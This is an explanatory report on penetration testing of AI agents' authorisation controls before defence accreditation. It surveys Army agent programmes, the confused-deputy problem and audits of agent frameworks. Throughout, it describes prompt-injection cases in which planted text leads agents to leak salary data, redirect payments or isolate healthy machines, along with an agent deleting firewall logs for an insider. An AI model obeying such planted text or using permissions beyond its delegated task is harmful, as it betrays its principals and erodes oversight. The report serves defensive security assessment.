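# Independent penetration testing of AI agents' authorisation controls before defence accreditation

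## AI agents, accreditation and the two meanings of authorisation

Independent penetration testing of an AI agent's authorisation controls is a security test done before a defence organisation lets the agent work on its networks. A team with no stake in the agent attacks the mechanisms that limit what it may do and reports which ones failed. The report goes to an official, who must decide whether the organisation can accept the remaining risk. Defence organisations call this decision accreditation, and the official is accountable for its consequences.

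### How an agent works

An AI agent combines a language model, which produces text in response to text, with software that can act on the model's output. A hypothetical agent helps defend a military network. Its developers have given it tools, which are functions its software can run, such as one that searches log files and another that disconnects a computer from the network. The model computes each output from text called the context, which at first contains the developers' instructions, a description of the tools and an analyst's request to look into an alert.

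The model's output may be a prose answer or a tool call, which is a short structured text that names a tool and supplies its arguments (for example, a log search tool, with a machine and a six-hour period as arguments). Software outside the model reads the call, runs the tool with whatever access rights the agent holds, and adds the result to the context. The model then computes its next output from the longer context. The loop continues until an output contains no tool call or the software reaches a limit on time, steps or cost.

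The model in such a loop only produces text. The surrounding software runs the calls, such as one that disconnects a computer from the network. An authorisation control is a mechanism in that software that can refuse a call or hold it for a person to approve. Because the control sits outside the model, its strength need not depend on how well the model behaves.

The same loop makes the agent vulnerable, because tool results enter the context alongside the instructions. A line that an intruder has planted in a log file reaches the model as text, just as the analyst's request does, and the model may treat it as an instruction. Security engineers call this prompt injection. Each call also depends on earlier results, so the developers cannot specify the exact sequence of calls in advance, as they could for an ordinary script.

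### Where defence uses agents now

The US Army's Cyber Command (ARCYBER), which secures, defends and attacks networks, set up a small unit called Task Force Lexington in April 2026 to build AI agents for the Army's networks. *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (Lawrence, 2026) reported on its progress, based on a conference speech by the commander, Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, on 12 October. The task force began with a handful of roles, such as data engineer and exploitation analyst, and has since mapped out a whole Cyber Protection Team of agents. The agents first train and operate in a sandbox, cut off from live systems, and the command then lets them onto the Army's part of the Department of Defense Information Network "over time". Some were working there by August, when SC Media's *Army establishes new task force to explore AI in cyber command* reported that 17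 agentic elements were scanning the network each day.

The agents gain autonomy in stages. According to TechRadar's *US Army gives AI agents cyber jobs*, an agent must obtain a job qualification approval before its first mission, based on standards comparable to those for human personnel. People check its work and retrain it when it errs. *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026) reports that a governance board inside the command then decides whether the agent may continue a task unsupervised. Eubank wants to base the agents' guardrails on human operators' years of experience, and then to "incrementally reduce the guardrails over time".

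Eubank said that all of the work keeps a human in the loop for now. That could mean that a person approves each tool call before it runs, or that a person reviews the agent's finished work and sends the agent back for retraining. The practice MeriTalk (2026) reported from the same speech sounds closer to the second, since each machine team "checks in with the human team daily". A daily check will find errors, but it cannot stop a call that has already run, so unless people approve each call, a control in the software has to refuse the harmful ones. He also said that none of the agents had "strayed to this point". Those agents had narrow duties and were closely watched, so his assurance is weak evidence of how they will behave once the command loosens their limits or an adversary tries to mislead them.

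Project Griffin, a pilot for the same network, moves from finding intruders to acting against them. The Army asked industry for a system that takes in feeds from its sensors and carries out defensive actions through existing security products, according to *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs* (Lawrence, 2026). Administrators must be able to set and audit the confidence thresholds that govern the agents' responses, stop pending autonomous actions within seconds, and reverse commands the agents have triggered. The system must also keep a full audit trail. Wayne Sok, a product manager on the Army's defensive cyber side, explained these requirements by saying that if vulnerable agents roam the network and adversaries attack them, "now we're exposed". On 26 October the Army announced a $2.6 million pilot with Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology, according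 to MeriTalk's *Army Launches Project Gatekeeper to Speed Commercial Software Cyber Reviews*. How far these agents may act alone is still undecided. Eubank, quoted by The Vanguard USA, asked "are we as humans ready to let the agent actually take action?"

ARCYBER also has more aggressive plans. Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026), drawing on documents The Intercept uncovered, describes a project named ECHOTRIBBLE. Its agents would enter an adversary's network, copy themselves to nearby devices and then erase themselves. According to the project's web page, the tool "must operate with minimal human oversight". It is unknown whether a working version exists. If one does, most of its limits would have to come from software, because few people would be in a position to intervene.

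Far more people meet agents in office work. GenAI.mil is the portal through which the US Department of Defense (DoD), which the present administration calls the Department of War, offers commercial AI models to its staff. In March 2026 Google added Agent Designer, which lets staff who cannot program create agents by describing them in plain language. The agents handle unclassified tasks of several steps, such as drafting award submissions (ExecutiveGov, *Google Adds Agent Designer to Gemini for Government*). By the start of July the portal had 1.7 million users and more than 100,000 custom agents, according to the department's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). Grok and ChatGPT joined Google's Gemini there at the end of August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). In September, Graham (2026) reported that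 more than 2 million people had used the portal in one week (*GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*).

*How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*, a November Defense One page sponsored by Google, puts the number of custom agents above half a million. The figure gives a sense of scale, but Google has an interest in a large number, and the count is little guide to how many agents remain in use or what tools they have. DoD reported 378 AI use cases across the department as of February, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress. The two figures count different things, but with agents in the hundreds of thousands, it is hard to see how an official could examine each one separately. An official can more plausibly judge the platform and rely on its controls to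 contain whatever staff build on it.

Field units are also building AI tools. A team working from a tent at Fort Campbell with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division built an agent that cut one cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15, its leader said on 6 November (MeriTalk, *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*). *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo, built about 33 apps in the first two weeks of the war. Its team used a product that orchestrates agents inside the Maven data platform. The report relies on one official's interview with one outlet. The official said the aim was to give operators a first working version within 24 hours of their bringing a problem, which is much faster than security reviews have usually been.

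### Permission for an action, approval of a system

"Authorisation" has two meanings in this field, and people who work on agents run into both, sometimes in the same meeting.

To a software engineer, authorisation means deciding whether someone may do a particular thing. It follows authentication, which establishes who is asking. When the network-defence agent issues a call to isolate a laptop, a check compares the agent's rights, the person it works for and the laptop with a set of rules, then allows or blocks the call. Software usually makes this decision, in a fraction of a second, and may make it thousands of times a day.

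To a US security official, authorisation means the approval of an entire system. Project Gatekeeper, which the Army launched in October to speed up its reviews of commercial software, is meant to help officials make "authority to operate" decisions about whole products. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Orders Review of Commercial AI, Cloud on Classified Networks* reports that on 27 October the Pentagon's research chief ordered a study of whether its components could share a common framework for this kind of authorisation, covering cloud and AI services on classified networks. A named person makes the decision based on documents and test results, and it may stand for years.

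Confusing the two meanings does practical harm. "The agent is authorised" could mean that an official has approved it for the network, or that it has permission to isolate laptops, and neither implies the other. Yet the official's approval depends on the software's permission checks. An official who accepts an agent because it cannot touch certain servers is assuming that the software will refuse every call to touch them. If the software fails to do so under attack, the actual risk differs from the one the official accepted.

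Below, therefore, authorisation means only the decision whether an agent may take a given action. Approval of the whole system is accreditation, and the person who gives it is the accrediting official, whom US documents call the authorising official. (Those documents are changing in another respect: MeriTalk reported in October that President Trump had directed the executive branch to write "super intelligence", or SI, where it used to write AI.)

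### Accreditation in outline

DoD follows the Risk Management Framework, a sequence of steps from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards body. AI systems are not exempt. The *Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (DoD, 2025) keeps the requirement that every DoD system be assessed and accredited, and its guidance also covers systems that contractors run for DoD. Britain and Australia have their own procedures, but the basic division of labour is easiest to see in the American one, where the main roles are system owner, assessor and accrediting official.

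The system owner is responsible for acquiring, building, running and maintaining the system. After some preparation, the owner categorises it by how much damage would follow if outsiders read its information, if someone altered it, or if it became unavailable. The last two matter a great deal for the network-defence agent, since a false alarm could cut a headquarters off from its own computers. Secrecy is harder to judge for an AI system than for a database. In MeriTalk's November report, Garrett Lee of the software company Broadcom gave the example of a system that reads maintenance schedules, supply data and deployment plans, each properly protected, and produces an assessment that none of them contains, of which units will soon be unfit to deploy. DoD therefore recommends that owners review an AI system's outputs, at least whenever its accreditation comes up for renewal, and consider whether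 the system belongs in a higher category.

The category determines the baseline of controls, which here means safeguards of any kind, from backups and staff training to the authorisation controls inside the agent's software. Owners may tailor the baseline, but DoD does not let them skip steps or accept unmanageable risks when they do, and they must record each deviation in the system's security plan. The owner then has the engineers implement the controls, for instance by writing a rule that blocks any call to isolate a machine on a protected list.

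Next the assessor checks whether the controls work by reading the documents, questioning the staff and testing the system. Penetration testing is part of this stage. The assessor then reports any control that is missing, faulty or ineffective, and may recommend a course of action, but has no power to accept a risk on the organisation's behalf.

That power belongs to the accrediting official, who weighs the remaining risk against the need for the system. The official may approve the system, approve it on conditions, such as requiring a person to confirm every isolation, or turn it down. Weaknesses that remain open go into a plan of action and milestones, with an owner and a date for each. DoD lets its organisations set their own tolerance for risk in using AI, so officials in two commands could read the same test report and decide differently. They cannot pass the decision to a machine. Eubank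 described a similar limit for operations in the remarks that TechRadar carried, saying, "We have not turned any agents loose to assume risk on their own behalf".

After approval, the owner monitors the system, and the official may reopen the decision if the system changes. AI systems are likely to change. DoD points out that owners may update the training data, add models or change the technical approach while a system is in operation. ARCYBER's practice also changes the system, because each time the command relaxes a guardrail, the agent can do something it could not do when the assessor examined it. Earlier test results may then have lost part of their value even if the model is identical.

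The department is trying to shorten this process. Some vendors used to wait six to eight months or longer for a review. The Army says Gatekeeper can finish that review in minutes by scanning code and producing the compliance documents automatically. Edwards reported that DoD is also piloting AI agents to do part of the accreditation paperwork. Even with faster paperwork, the official has to answer the same question, and the answer can be no more reliable than the tests it is based on.

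### Verification, validation and accreditation

Engineers describe those tests as verification and validation, terms that outsiders easily confuse. Verification checks whether the developers built the system to its specification, and validation checks whether the system is fit for its intended use. In accreditation, the responsible official then decides whether to accept it for that use.

Suppose the specification allows the network-defence agent to isolate a workstation when the agent's confidence in an intrusion exceeds 90 per cent, but never to isolate a machine on the protected list. To verify the agent, testers give it cases on both sides of the threshold, try every route they can find to make it isolate a listed machine, and check that the software refuses each forbidden call. Assume that the software refuses them all.

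Validation starts from the work the agent is there to do. On a deployed network, the testers might discover that a medical unit receives its evacuation requests on an ordinary laptop that nobody put on the list. The agent would isolate that laptop exactly as specified, and the unit would stop receiving requests. Or they might find that when the model reports 90 per cent confidence, its verdict is correct only six times in ten. In either case the agent meets its specification but is unfit for the task, and more testing against the specification would not have revealed the fault.

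Suppose the owner corrects the list and the threshold, and the agent passes both kinds of test. The accrediting official still has to decide. On a garrison network, where technicians can reconnect a laptop within minutes, the official might let the agent isolate workstations on its own. On the deployed network, the same official might require a person to approve each isolation, or might refuse the agent, because a single mistake could lead to deaths. Conversely, an official facing an active intrusion may accept an agent with known faults, for a limited period and on a limited set of machines, because the analysts cannot keep up without it.

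## What an agent's authorisation controls must guarantee

Testers can assume that planted text will one day lead the model in the network-defence agent to propose a forbidden call, so they attack the software that should refuse it. They also test everything that software consults before it allows a call: the register of users and agents, the rules, the credentials and the record of approvals. The test includes the log as well, since investigators will rely on it afterwards.

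### One call, from proposal to execution

Suppose an analyst asks the agent to look into an alert, and the model proposes isolating a laptop. The call first goes to a policy enforcement point, which can block it before it reaches the network. In a complete design, six things then happen.

1. The software establishes which agent issued the call and which person the agent is working for. Each of them is a principal, meaning a person, agent or service with its own identity and rights.
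2. A policy decision point compares the call with the rules. It needs the arguments as well as the tool's name, because the rules may allow the isolation of this laptop and forbid that of the next one. The result is to allow the call, refuse it or hold it.
3. If the result is to hold the call, a person with the right to approve isolations reads it and approves or rejects it.
4. A credential service issues a short-lived credential for this call, so that the agent never keeps a standing password to the isolation tool.
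5. The enforcement point runs the call with that credential, or blocks it.
6. The software writes a log entry that records the requester, the agent, the arguments, the rule that applied and the outcome.

Much depends on where the system enforces authorisation. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 sources and works through an example on paper. A user asks a calendar assistant to summarise the week's meetings, and one invitation contains planted instructions to send the user's salary details to an outside address. The software allows the first call, which reads the calendar, but refuses the next two, which would fetch the salary record and send the email. It can refuse them without recognising the planted text as an attack, because the user delegated only calendar reading and the request came from an untrusted source.

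The outcome depends on where the enforcement point is. An enforcement point next to the model can inspect tool names and arguments, but a sub-agent can bypass it by reaching the mail tool another way. One at the mail service is harder to bypass, but it receives only a valid credential and an outside address, which do not show whether the user wanted the message sent. Surapani and colleagues conclude that a system needs enforcement at several layers. Their example is an argument rather than an experiment, but testers could usefully start by looking for any route to a tool that bypasses the check.

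### Seven properties to falsify

A tester restates the design as properties and tries to break each of them. One call that gets through is enough.

| Property | A violation in the network-defence agent |
|---|---|
| The software checks every call | A sub-agent reaches the isolation tool by a route with no check |
| The requester's rights bound the action | An analyst who may only read logs gets a laptop isolated |
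| Delegated rights never grow | A sub-agent with the task of searching logs can also isolate machines |
| Approval covers only the exact action approved | A supervisor approves the isolation of one laptop and the agent isolates another |
| Revocation takes effect | An analyst loses her access, and a task she started goes on isolating machines |
| Refusal is the default | The rights database goes offline and the software lets calls through |
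| The log identifies the real requester | The log shows only the agent's service account |

Security engineers call checking every access "complete mediation", a principle that Surapani and colleagues credit to Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 work. It is harder to achieve with agents because their developers cannot foresee the sequence of calls.

Delegation is when one principal passes some of its rights to another, such as an analyst to an agent, or an agent to a sub-agent. Each hand-over may narrow the rights but must not add to them. In practice, context tends to get lost. For example, an orchestrating agent gives a sub-agent a summary of the task, and the sub-agent then calls a tool with a credential that identifies the software but not the user. Surapani and colleagues found a case in the documentation of Amazon Bedrock Agents, a cloud platform for building agents, where one agent invokes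 another under the permissions of its service role instead of a narrowed copy of the rights the user delegated. The role is well authenticated, so a log can attribute every call to it, but nothing in the arrangement represents the human the agent acts for.

Human approval is a weak control if the prompt reads only "Allow this action?", because the approver cannot judge what authority they are granting. Surapani and colleagues propose that prompts show the operation, its target, its arguments and the sources that influenced the request, and that they appear only for consequential actions, since people who see too many approve them mechanically. The software must also tie each approval to what the approver read. Otherwise, the model could change the target after the supervisor approves, or one approval could work twice, and the agent would take an action nobody approved.

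Revocation is different from expiry. A credential may still have an hour left when the task finishes or the analyst cancels it, and a call that was valid as the first step of a task may no longer be valid as the fiftieth. A system that relies on expiry alone will keep accepting such calls until the credential expires.

Even in a complete log, a digital signature can prove which key delegated the authority but not that the key's owner intended the particular call a model later derived from a general request.

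### The confused deputy

Of these properties, agents most easily break the rule that an action must stay within the requester's rights. A program that breaks it is a confused deputy, meaning that someone has induced it to use its privileges for a person who lacks them. The term goes back to a 1988 paper by Hardy on operating systems, so the problem is much older than language models.

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, give it an exact form. Let R be the set of permitted accesses, written as pairs, so that (a, b) ∈ R means that a may access b. An action that accesses some target makes the agent a confused deputy when

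(user, target) ∉ R and (agent, target) ∈ R.

In words, the user lacks the right, the agent holds it, and the action uses it.

In one example, an employee asks an agent to show everyone's salary. The employee has logged in properly but has no right to the personnel database. The agent does, because it also performs administrative tasks. The database accepts the agent's valid credential, and the employee receives the salaries without anyone stealing a password or planting text. The failure occurs because the software checks only the agent's right to the data. It should also check the employee's, so that the agent acts with the rights of the person it is working for and not with its own wider ones.

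The relation is useful only if R is detailed enough. Employees may normally see only their own salary, so a single entry for "the personnel database" is too coarse. R must define the rights to each record, either one by one or through a rule that produces the same result. R must also be stored where the model cannot alter it. Siu and colleagues describe an agent that reads in a malicious document that a user has temporary administrator rights, and stores this claim in its memory. In a later session the agent acts on the claim, although R itself contains no such entry.

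Siu and colleagues also offer a general definition of a secure action with four conditions, and they class the confused deputy as a breach of the condition on sources. But that condition requires only that whoever gave the instruction is authenticated, and the employee's instruction meets it. Another condition, on the flow of information, would catch the query if the software attributes its text to the employee, but not if it attributes the text to the agent that composed it. Testing the simple relation directly is therefore safer than relying on the general definition.

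The framework also covers only one agent working for one user. Siu and colleagues acknowledge that it does not specify how rights should carry over when one agent hands a task to another, and that R would need extending to cover chains of delegation.

### Having a tool and being allowed to use it

Developers usually build an agent with a framework, a library of ready-made code that runs the loop and passes the model's calls to the tools. If frameworks included the necessary checks, testers could concentrate on how each developer had configured them.

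*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) separates two controls that developers often conflate. Capability gating determines which tools are available to an agent. Per-call authorisation checks each concrete call, with its arguments, requester and session, before it runs. Giving an agent a refund tool lets it issue refunds, but does not determine whether it may refund a particular sum to a particular account. Checking the format of the arguments does not help much, because an attacker's account number has the same format as a customer's.

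The audit, published in June 2026, covered LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payments company Stripe. Mellafe Zuvic, an independent researcher, read the public code of each at a fixed version to see whether, by default, the software checks the argument values in each call the model emits against a policy and refuses the call if the check fails. All three limited which tools an agent had, but none checked each call this way by default.

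LangChain looks up the tool by name, usually checks the structure of the arguments, then runs the tool. It requires human approval only if the developer adds that step. LlamaIndex works in much the same way. If the model names a tool that does not exist, LlamaIndex returns a "not found" result to the model and raises no security event. Stripe's toolkit has a list of permitted actions and a restricted key, and within those limits it forwards the amount, customer and other values that the model supplied. The audit did not cover Stripe's remote servers, which may check more.

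To confirm that the gap was real, Mellafe Zuvic scripted a model output that redirected a merchant's payouts to an unverified account and passed it through LangChain's normal code with a mock payment system, and the change went through. A companion test measured how often 27 models attempted an unauthorised call when planted text presented it as part of the task. The average was 60 per cent for 12 cheaper models and 19 per cent for 15 flagship models, though some flagships scored high. The test ran in a sandbox and the two averages have no confidence intervals, but the results suggest that a developer should not rely on the model to refuse.

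The proposed remedy, ScopeGate, sits between the model and the tools and works through five stages:

- Is the tool listed in the policy?
- Are the restricted arguments, such as account numbers, on their approved lists?
- Is any sum of money within a ceiling?
- If the tool needs one, does the call come with a key that stops the same request from running twice?
- Refuse anything that has not passed every stage, including any call that causes an error.

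The operator writes the policy, and no model output may influence it. If the model could add an account to the approved list, an attacker who controlled the model could too.

In tests, ScopeGate refused all 48 of a prepared set of unauthorised calls. Mellafe Zuvic then had another model attack it for 40 rounds, telling the model the reason for each refusal. ScopeGate refused all 29 unauthorised attempts in that run; nine others were malformed and two were legitimate. In a separate trial, it allowed all ten legitimate calls. The prepared set also exposed a fault in an early version, which had allowed a payment whose amount was "not a number", a special value that returns false when tested for being above the ceiling. The tool now accepts an amount only if it can establish that the amount is within range. The fault shows why refusal has to be the default, since a check that looks only for known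 grounds to refuse will allow any case its author did not anticipate.

The same person wrote the tool and the tests, and the paper states that the results hold only for these attacks. The published algorithm also falls short of the paper's own definition of per-call authorisation, because it never checks who made the request. It would block a payment to an unlisted account for any requester, but if the salary tool were on its list, it would allow the employee's query unless the operator had written a separate policy for each user. It also does not check any argument for which the operator has not drawn up a list.

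### Passing rights from one agent to another

A per-call check can also work correctly and still allow a call it should block. If it trusts the credentials it receives, it will allow a call from a sub-agent whose credential is stolen or far broader than its task requires. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 31 August 2026) examines whether an agent can exceed the rights delegated to it, assuming that an attacker controls everything the model outputs.

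They consider four threats: the confused deputy, credential theft, planted text that leads an agent to acquire wider permissions, and a compromised sub-agent with more rights than its task needs. From these they derive eight requirements. Some match properties in the table above, such as rights that can only narrow, prompt revocation, a complete audit trail and authorisation decisions made outside the model. The others are that credentials should trace back to a human grant, work only for the agent that received them, expire soon and use keys that change regularly.

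Their four subjects were the frameworks LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. The table shows that the methods were uneven and lists the June audit's methods alongside them.

| Software | Who examined it, and how | Controls present by default |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain and LangGraph | Mellafe Zuvic read the code and ran a scripted call | Limits on tools, no check of argument values |
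| LlamaIndex | Mellafe Zuvic read the code and ran a scripted call | Limits on tools, no check of argument values |
| Stripe Agent Toolkit | Mellafe Zuvic read the public code | Limits on actions and keys, no check of amounts or recipients |
| LangGraph | Dantuluri and Sundi ran a scripted agent | None of the eight requirements |
| CrewAI and AutoGen | Dantuluri and Sundi inspected the code | None of the eight requirements |
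| MCP | Dantuluri and Sundi read the specification | Some of the eight, mostly in part |

MCP's rules tie each credential to one server, so that a thief cannot use it at another, and provide for short credential lifetimes. They do not narrow rights as one agent passes work to the next. The paper's finer ratings for MCP deserve little weight because they are inconsistent. One table lists partial key rotation and revocation but no audit trail, while another lists a partial audit trail but no key rotation or revocation. Actual installations may be weaker than the specification. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a survey of 7,973 live MCP servers, more than 40 per cent of which offered tools with no authentication.

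The two studies overlap only on LangGraph, so they directly corroborate each other only there. Both describe particular versions, and maintainers may have added checks since. Both found a missing layer that the agent's builder has to supply, rather than a bug for the maintainers to patch. For a defence agent, that layer may well be custom code that few people outside the project have examined.

Dantuluri and Sundi built such a layer, a broker through which every tool call must pass. At each hand-over it issues a new credential that covers no more than the old one, works only for the receiving agent and soon expires. They simulated 2,000 hand-overs in an environment with 8,100 possible actions. A compromised sub-agent could perform all 8,100 when agents passed on a shared credential, but only 1.5 on average with the broker. This difference follows almost directly from the design, because each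 credential lists only one or two actions. The attack results are more informative, as the broker withstood 11 attacks on the design itself and accepted none of 200,000 forged credentials. In a further test, an attacker with a stolen credential could use it by also presenting the victim's identity, as the designers expected. Narrow credentials are therefore of little use if an attacker can fool the system about which agent is presenting them.

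Both authors work for VotalAI, a company that sells a product based on the same principles. They have not released the broker, so outsiders cannot rerun the tests. They have also not yet connected it to any of the frameworks or to a live model.

### Privilege creep and stale decisions

Governments have started to ask for this layer. In May 2026 the cyber agencies of Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* as joint guidance. Its risk scenarios are illustrations rather than reported incidents, but they show how individually reasonable decisions can together cause a failure.

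In one scenario, an organisation deploys an agent to handle procurement approvals and correspondence with vendors. To reduce friction, it gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and evaluates those permissions only at deployment. Over time, other agents begin to act on the procurement agent's outputs without checking them. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and can use all the agent's permissions, including those to alter contracts and approve payments. The log records each action under the agent's trusted identity, so nothing looks wrong for some time.

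As the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners point out, this is a confused deputy, made worse by excess privilege. The agencies also warn of scope creep, but in this example the agent's permissions stay the same after the first day while more agents come to depend on it. Permissions themselves can also expand. Surapani and colleagues note that an agent approved to read a calendar may later gain access to email, files or payments without any change to its own code, because someone added a tool.

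In the other scenario, an agent sorts customer-support tickets and looks up accounts. The organisation adds a scheduling component from another company without thoroughly reviewing its privileges, and grants it broad access at start-up. When an attacker compromises that component, the agent keeps relying on cached authorisation decisions, which the software made earlier and stored, so it can call sensitive account functions that should require a fresh check for every request. Because the agent's environment is poorly separated from those of other agents, the attacker then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

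An "allow" decision that was correct when the software stored it may be wrong by the time the agent acts on it. A similar problem can arise within a single call. Siu and colleagues describe an agent that verifies who owns a file, but someone replaces the file before the agent uses it. In both cases the check gave the right result, so a log of decisions would show no error.

Speed is a weak reason to cache authorisation decisions. Dantuluri and Sundi measured about 2.6 microseconds per decision on a laptop, which is negligible compared with a model's response time. Querying a central service over a network would take longer, but probably still much less time than the model. Connectivity is a better reason for a deployed military unit, which may lose its link to the central service. If the link fails, a system that refuses by default will stop the network-defence agent from acting, perhaps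 in the middle of an attack, while a system that falls back on stored permissions will let it act on decisions that may be out of date. Someone has to choose between these behaviours before deployment, and testers need to know the choice so they can tell a failure from a design decision.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend controls that cover nearly all of the seven properties. Each agent should have its own cryptographic identity. A central decision point should verify identity and authorisation for every request, and high-impact actions should need credentials issued at the moment of use. Designers or operators, never the agent, should decide when a person must approve an action. Agents must not change their own privileges, and any delegation needs an expiry time and a recorded chain of grants. In uncertain cases the agent should stop and refer the matter to a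 person. Agents should have no write access to logs. The agencies also recommend regular penetration tests, although they consider evaluation methods for agents immature.

This advice does not spell out that an approval must cover only the exact action approved, so a system could follow most of it and still let an agent change the target after approval.

Their most restrictive advice is that organisations should only give agents "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". The National Security Agency, part of the US Department of Defense, co-wrote the guidance. The advice is hard to reconcile with Project Griffin, in which the Army wants agents to carry out defensive actions on its network. An official who accredits such an agent will be accepting more risk than the guidance recommends.

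### A valid permission and the wrong purpose

Suppose the analyst and the agent both have the right to isolate workstations. An intruder plants text in a log file, which leads the model to propose isolating a healthy workstation that is not on any protected list. The software checks the call, finds that both principals hold the right, and runs it. The access relation for the confused deputy does not apply, because the analyst lacks no right that the agent has. Yet nobody wanted that workstation isolated. Is this an authorisation failure?

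Siu and colleagues distinguish capability misuse from a failure of authorisation. In their example, a cooking assistant has legitimate access to its user's medical records and consults them although the user only asked for some recipes. The assistant had permission, but its action did not serve the task, so it lacked a different property, which they call action alignment. They still count this as a security breach, but a table of rights could not reveal it. A person or a system has to judge what the task required. Another language model can make that judgement, but Siu and colleagues doubt that it would do so consistently under attack. Separating the two gives testers clear verdicts on authorisation, because two people with the same table of rights will agree on whether a call broke it.

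Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, give the opposite answer. They define privilege escalation as any action outside the minimal set that the user's request requires. Isolating the healthy workstation is then an escalation, even if the table of rights permits it. Their definition follows the principle of least privilege, under which a permission should extend only as far as the task needs, so an agent that uses it for anything else has exceeded its authority. Applying the definition requires knowing the minimal set. Ji and colleagues assume an oracle that defines it, but concede that it is often unknown in advance. Taken literally, their definition would also count a single unnecessary log search as an escalation. Many requests also have more than one good solution, in which case there may be no single minimal set.

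A third scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggests how to narrow the disagreement. An update agent has broad write access to company devices so that it can install patches. An insider asks it to install a patch and also to clear the firewall logs, and it does both. The insider is outside the privileged IT group, so the agent is probably a confused deputy as well. But if an administrator entitled to delete logs had asked, the request would have satisfied the access relation and the organisation would still have lost its evidence. The organisation could have prevented this without any judgement about purpose by denying the agent permission to delete firewall logs, which it does not need to install patches.

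Much of what people mean by purpose can be written as a rule in this way. The network-defence agent's permission could let it isolate a workstation only while that workstation has an open alert, and only for the analyst handling the alert. Under that rule, the call that the planted text produced is unauthorised on either definition, and a tester can record it as a failure. In the calendar example, the software similarly turns the user's request into permission to read one week's calendar and nothing else.

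Such rules will not stop all misuse. An intruder may be able to satisfy the rule by triggering a false alert for the healthy workstation. Other misuse appears only across several calls. For example, an agent may be allowed both to read a sensitive file and to send email, and do harm only by doing one after the other. Surapani and colleagues compared ten families of mechanisms with their own list of requirements and found that, at best, they only partly limit what an agent can accumulate from separately authorised accesses. Garrett Lee of Broadcom described a case of this kind, in which an AI system pieces together a readiness assessment from properly protected sources. No check on single calls would stop it.

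Testers can count a call as an authorisation failure when it breaks a rule or property that the controls are supposed to enforce, and report harmful calls that break no rule separately. Leaving those calls out would reward developers for writing lax rules, since an agent with permission to do everything can never exceed its permissions. The remedies also differ. Engineers must repair the software if a call breaks a rule, but if the rules allow a harmful call, the owner should narrow the permission or require a person to approve its use.

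## What penetration testing covers beyond unit and integration tests

Developers test an agent's authorisation controls first. Even if those tests pass, an accrediting official has a reason to delay the agent while a second team attacks it, because attackers look for different things than developers do.

### Six kinds of test

A hypothetical supply agent for an army brigade serves clerks, supply sergeants, logistics officers and auditors. It has three tools, which look up stock records, submit transfers and cancel transfers. It may submit transfers only for the requester's own unit, and transfers above $10,000 need a logistics officer's approval.

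A unit test runs one piece of code in isolation and compares the output with the result its developer expects. For example, the developers check that the function that applies the limit allows a $10,000 transfer and holds a $10,001 one. An integration test runs several parts together. For example, a scripted clerk requests a $12,000 generator, the software holds the transfer, a scripted officer approves it, and the developers check that the stock database shows one generator moved. They often replace the model with a fixed tool call so the test gives the same result every time. Suppose the supply agent passes all its unit and integration tests.

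A vulnerability scan is an automated search for known weaknesses. According to NIST's 2008 guide to security testing, a scanner sends a system prepared inputs and compares the responses with the signatures of known weaknesses. It might find that the agent's web server lacks a security update, but it has no signature for a broken $10,000 rule, because the rule exists only in this brigade's software. Scanners also rate each weakness separately. Several minor weaknesses may be dangerous together, so the low ratings can leave an assessor "falsely confident". The guide recommends penetration testing to judge weaknesses in combination.

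NIST SP 800-53, the catalogue from which US agencies draw their baseline controls, covers penetration testing in control CA-8. The control requires an organisation to conduct penetration testing but lets it decide which systems to test and how often. A brigade could therefore comply by testing its stock database every year and never testing the service that records approvals.

The discussion accompanying CA-8 describes penetration testing as going beyond automated scanning, with skilled people trying to duplicate an adversary's actions. In the standard method, testers analyse the system with full knowledge of it, list its potential vulnerabilities, and then find out which ones they can exploit. For the supply agent, they would read the rules, the code and the rights of the agent's service account before attempting an attack. They can then confirm a suspected weakness or estimate how well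 the system resists attack, within limits of time, resources and skill. An enhancement, CA-8(1), calls for an independent team.

NIST considers penetration testing especially important when an organisation moves from older to newer technology, and gives a change of network protocol as an example. Replacing a supply clerk's web form with an agent is arguably a bigger change. But NIST lists expertise in networks, operating systems and applications for testers, and doesn't mention language models. It is drafting sets of controls that adapt its catalogue of security controls to AI, and the proposed use cases include single agents and groups of agents.

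Another enhancement, CA-8(2), covers red-team exercises, which extend penetration testing to the whole organisation, including its ability to defend itself. The red team simulates an adversary who wants to compromise a mission, and may use email, telephone calls and conversation as well as technical attacks. NIST notes that penetration testing may take place mainly in a laboratory, whereas a red-team exercise can reflect real conditions. A red team that sets out to divert the brigade's fuel might telephone an officer and talk him into approving the transfer. This would be a valuable test of the brigade's officers, but it would not show whether the agent's software can be made to skip the approval.

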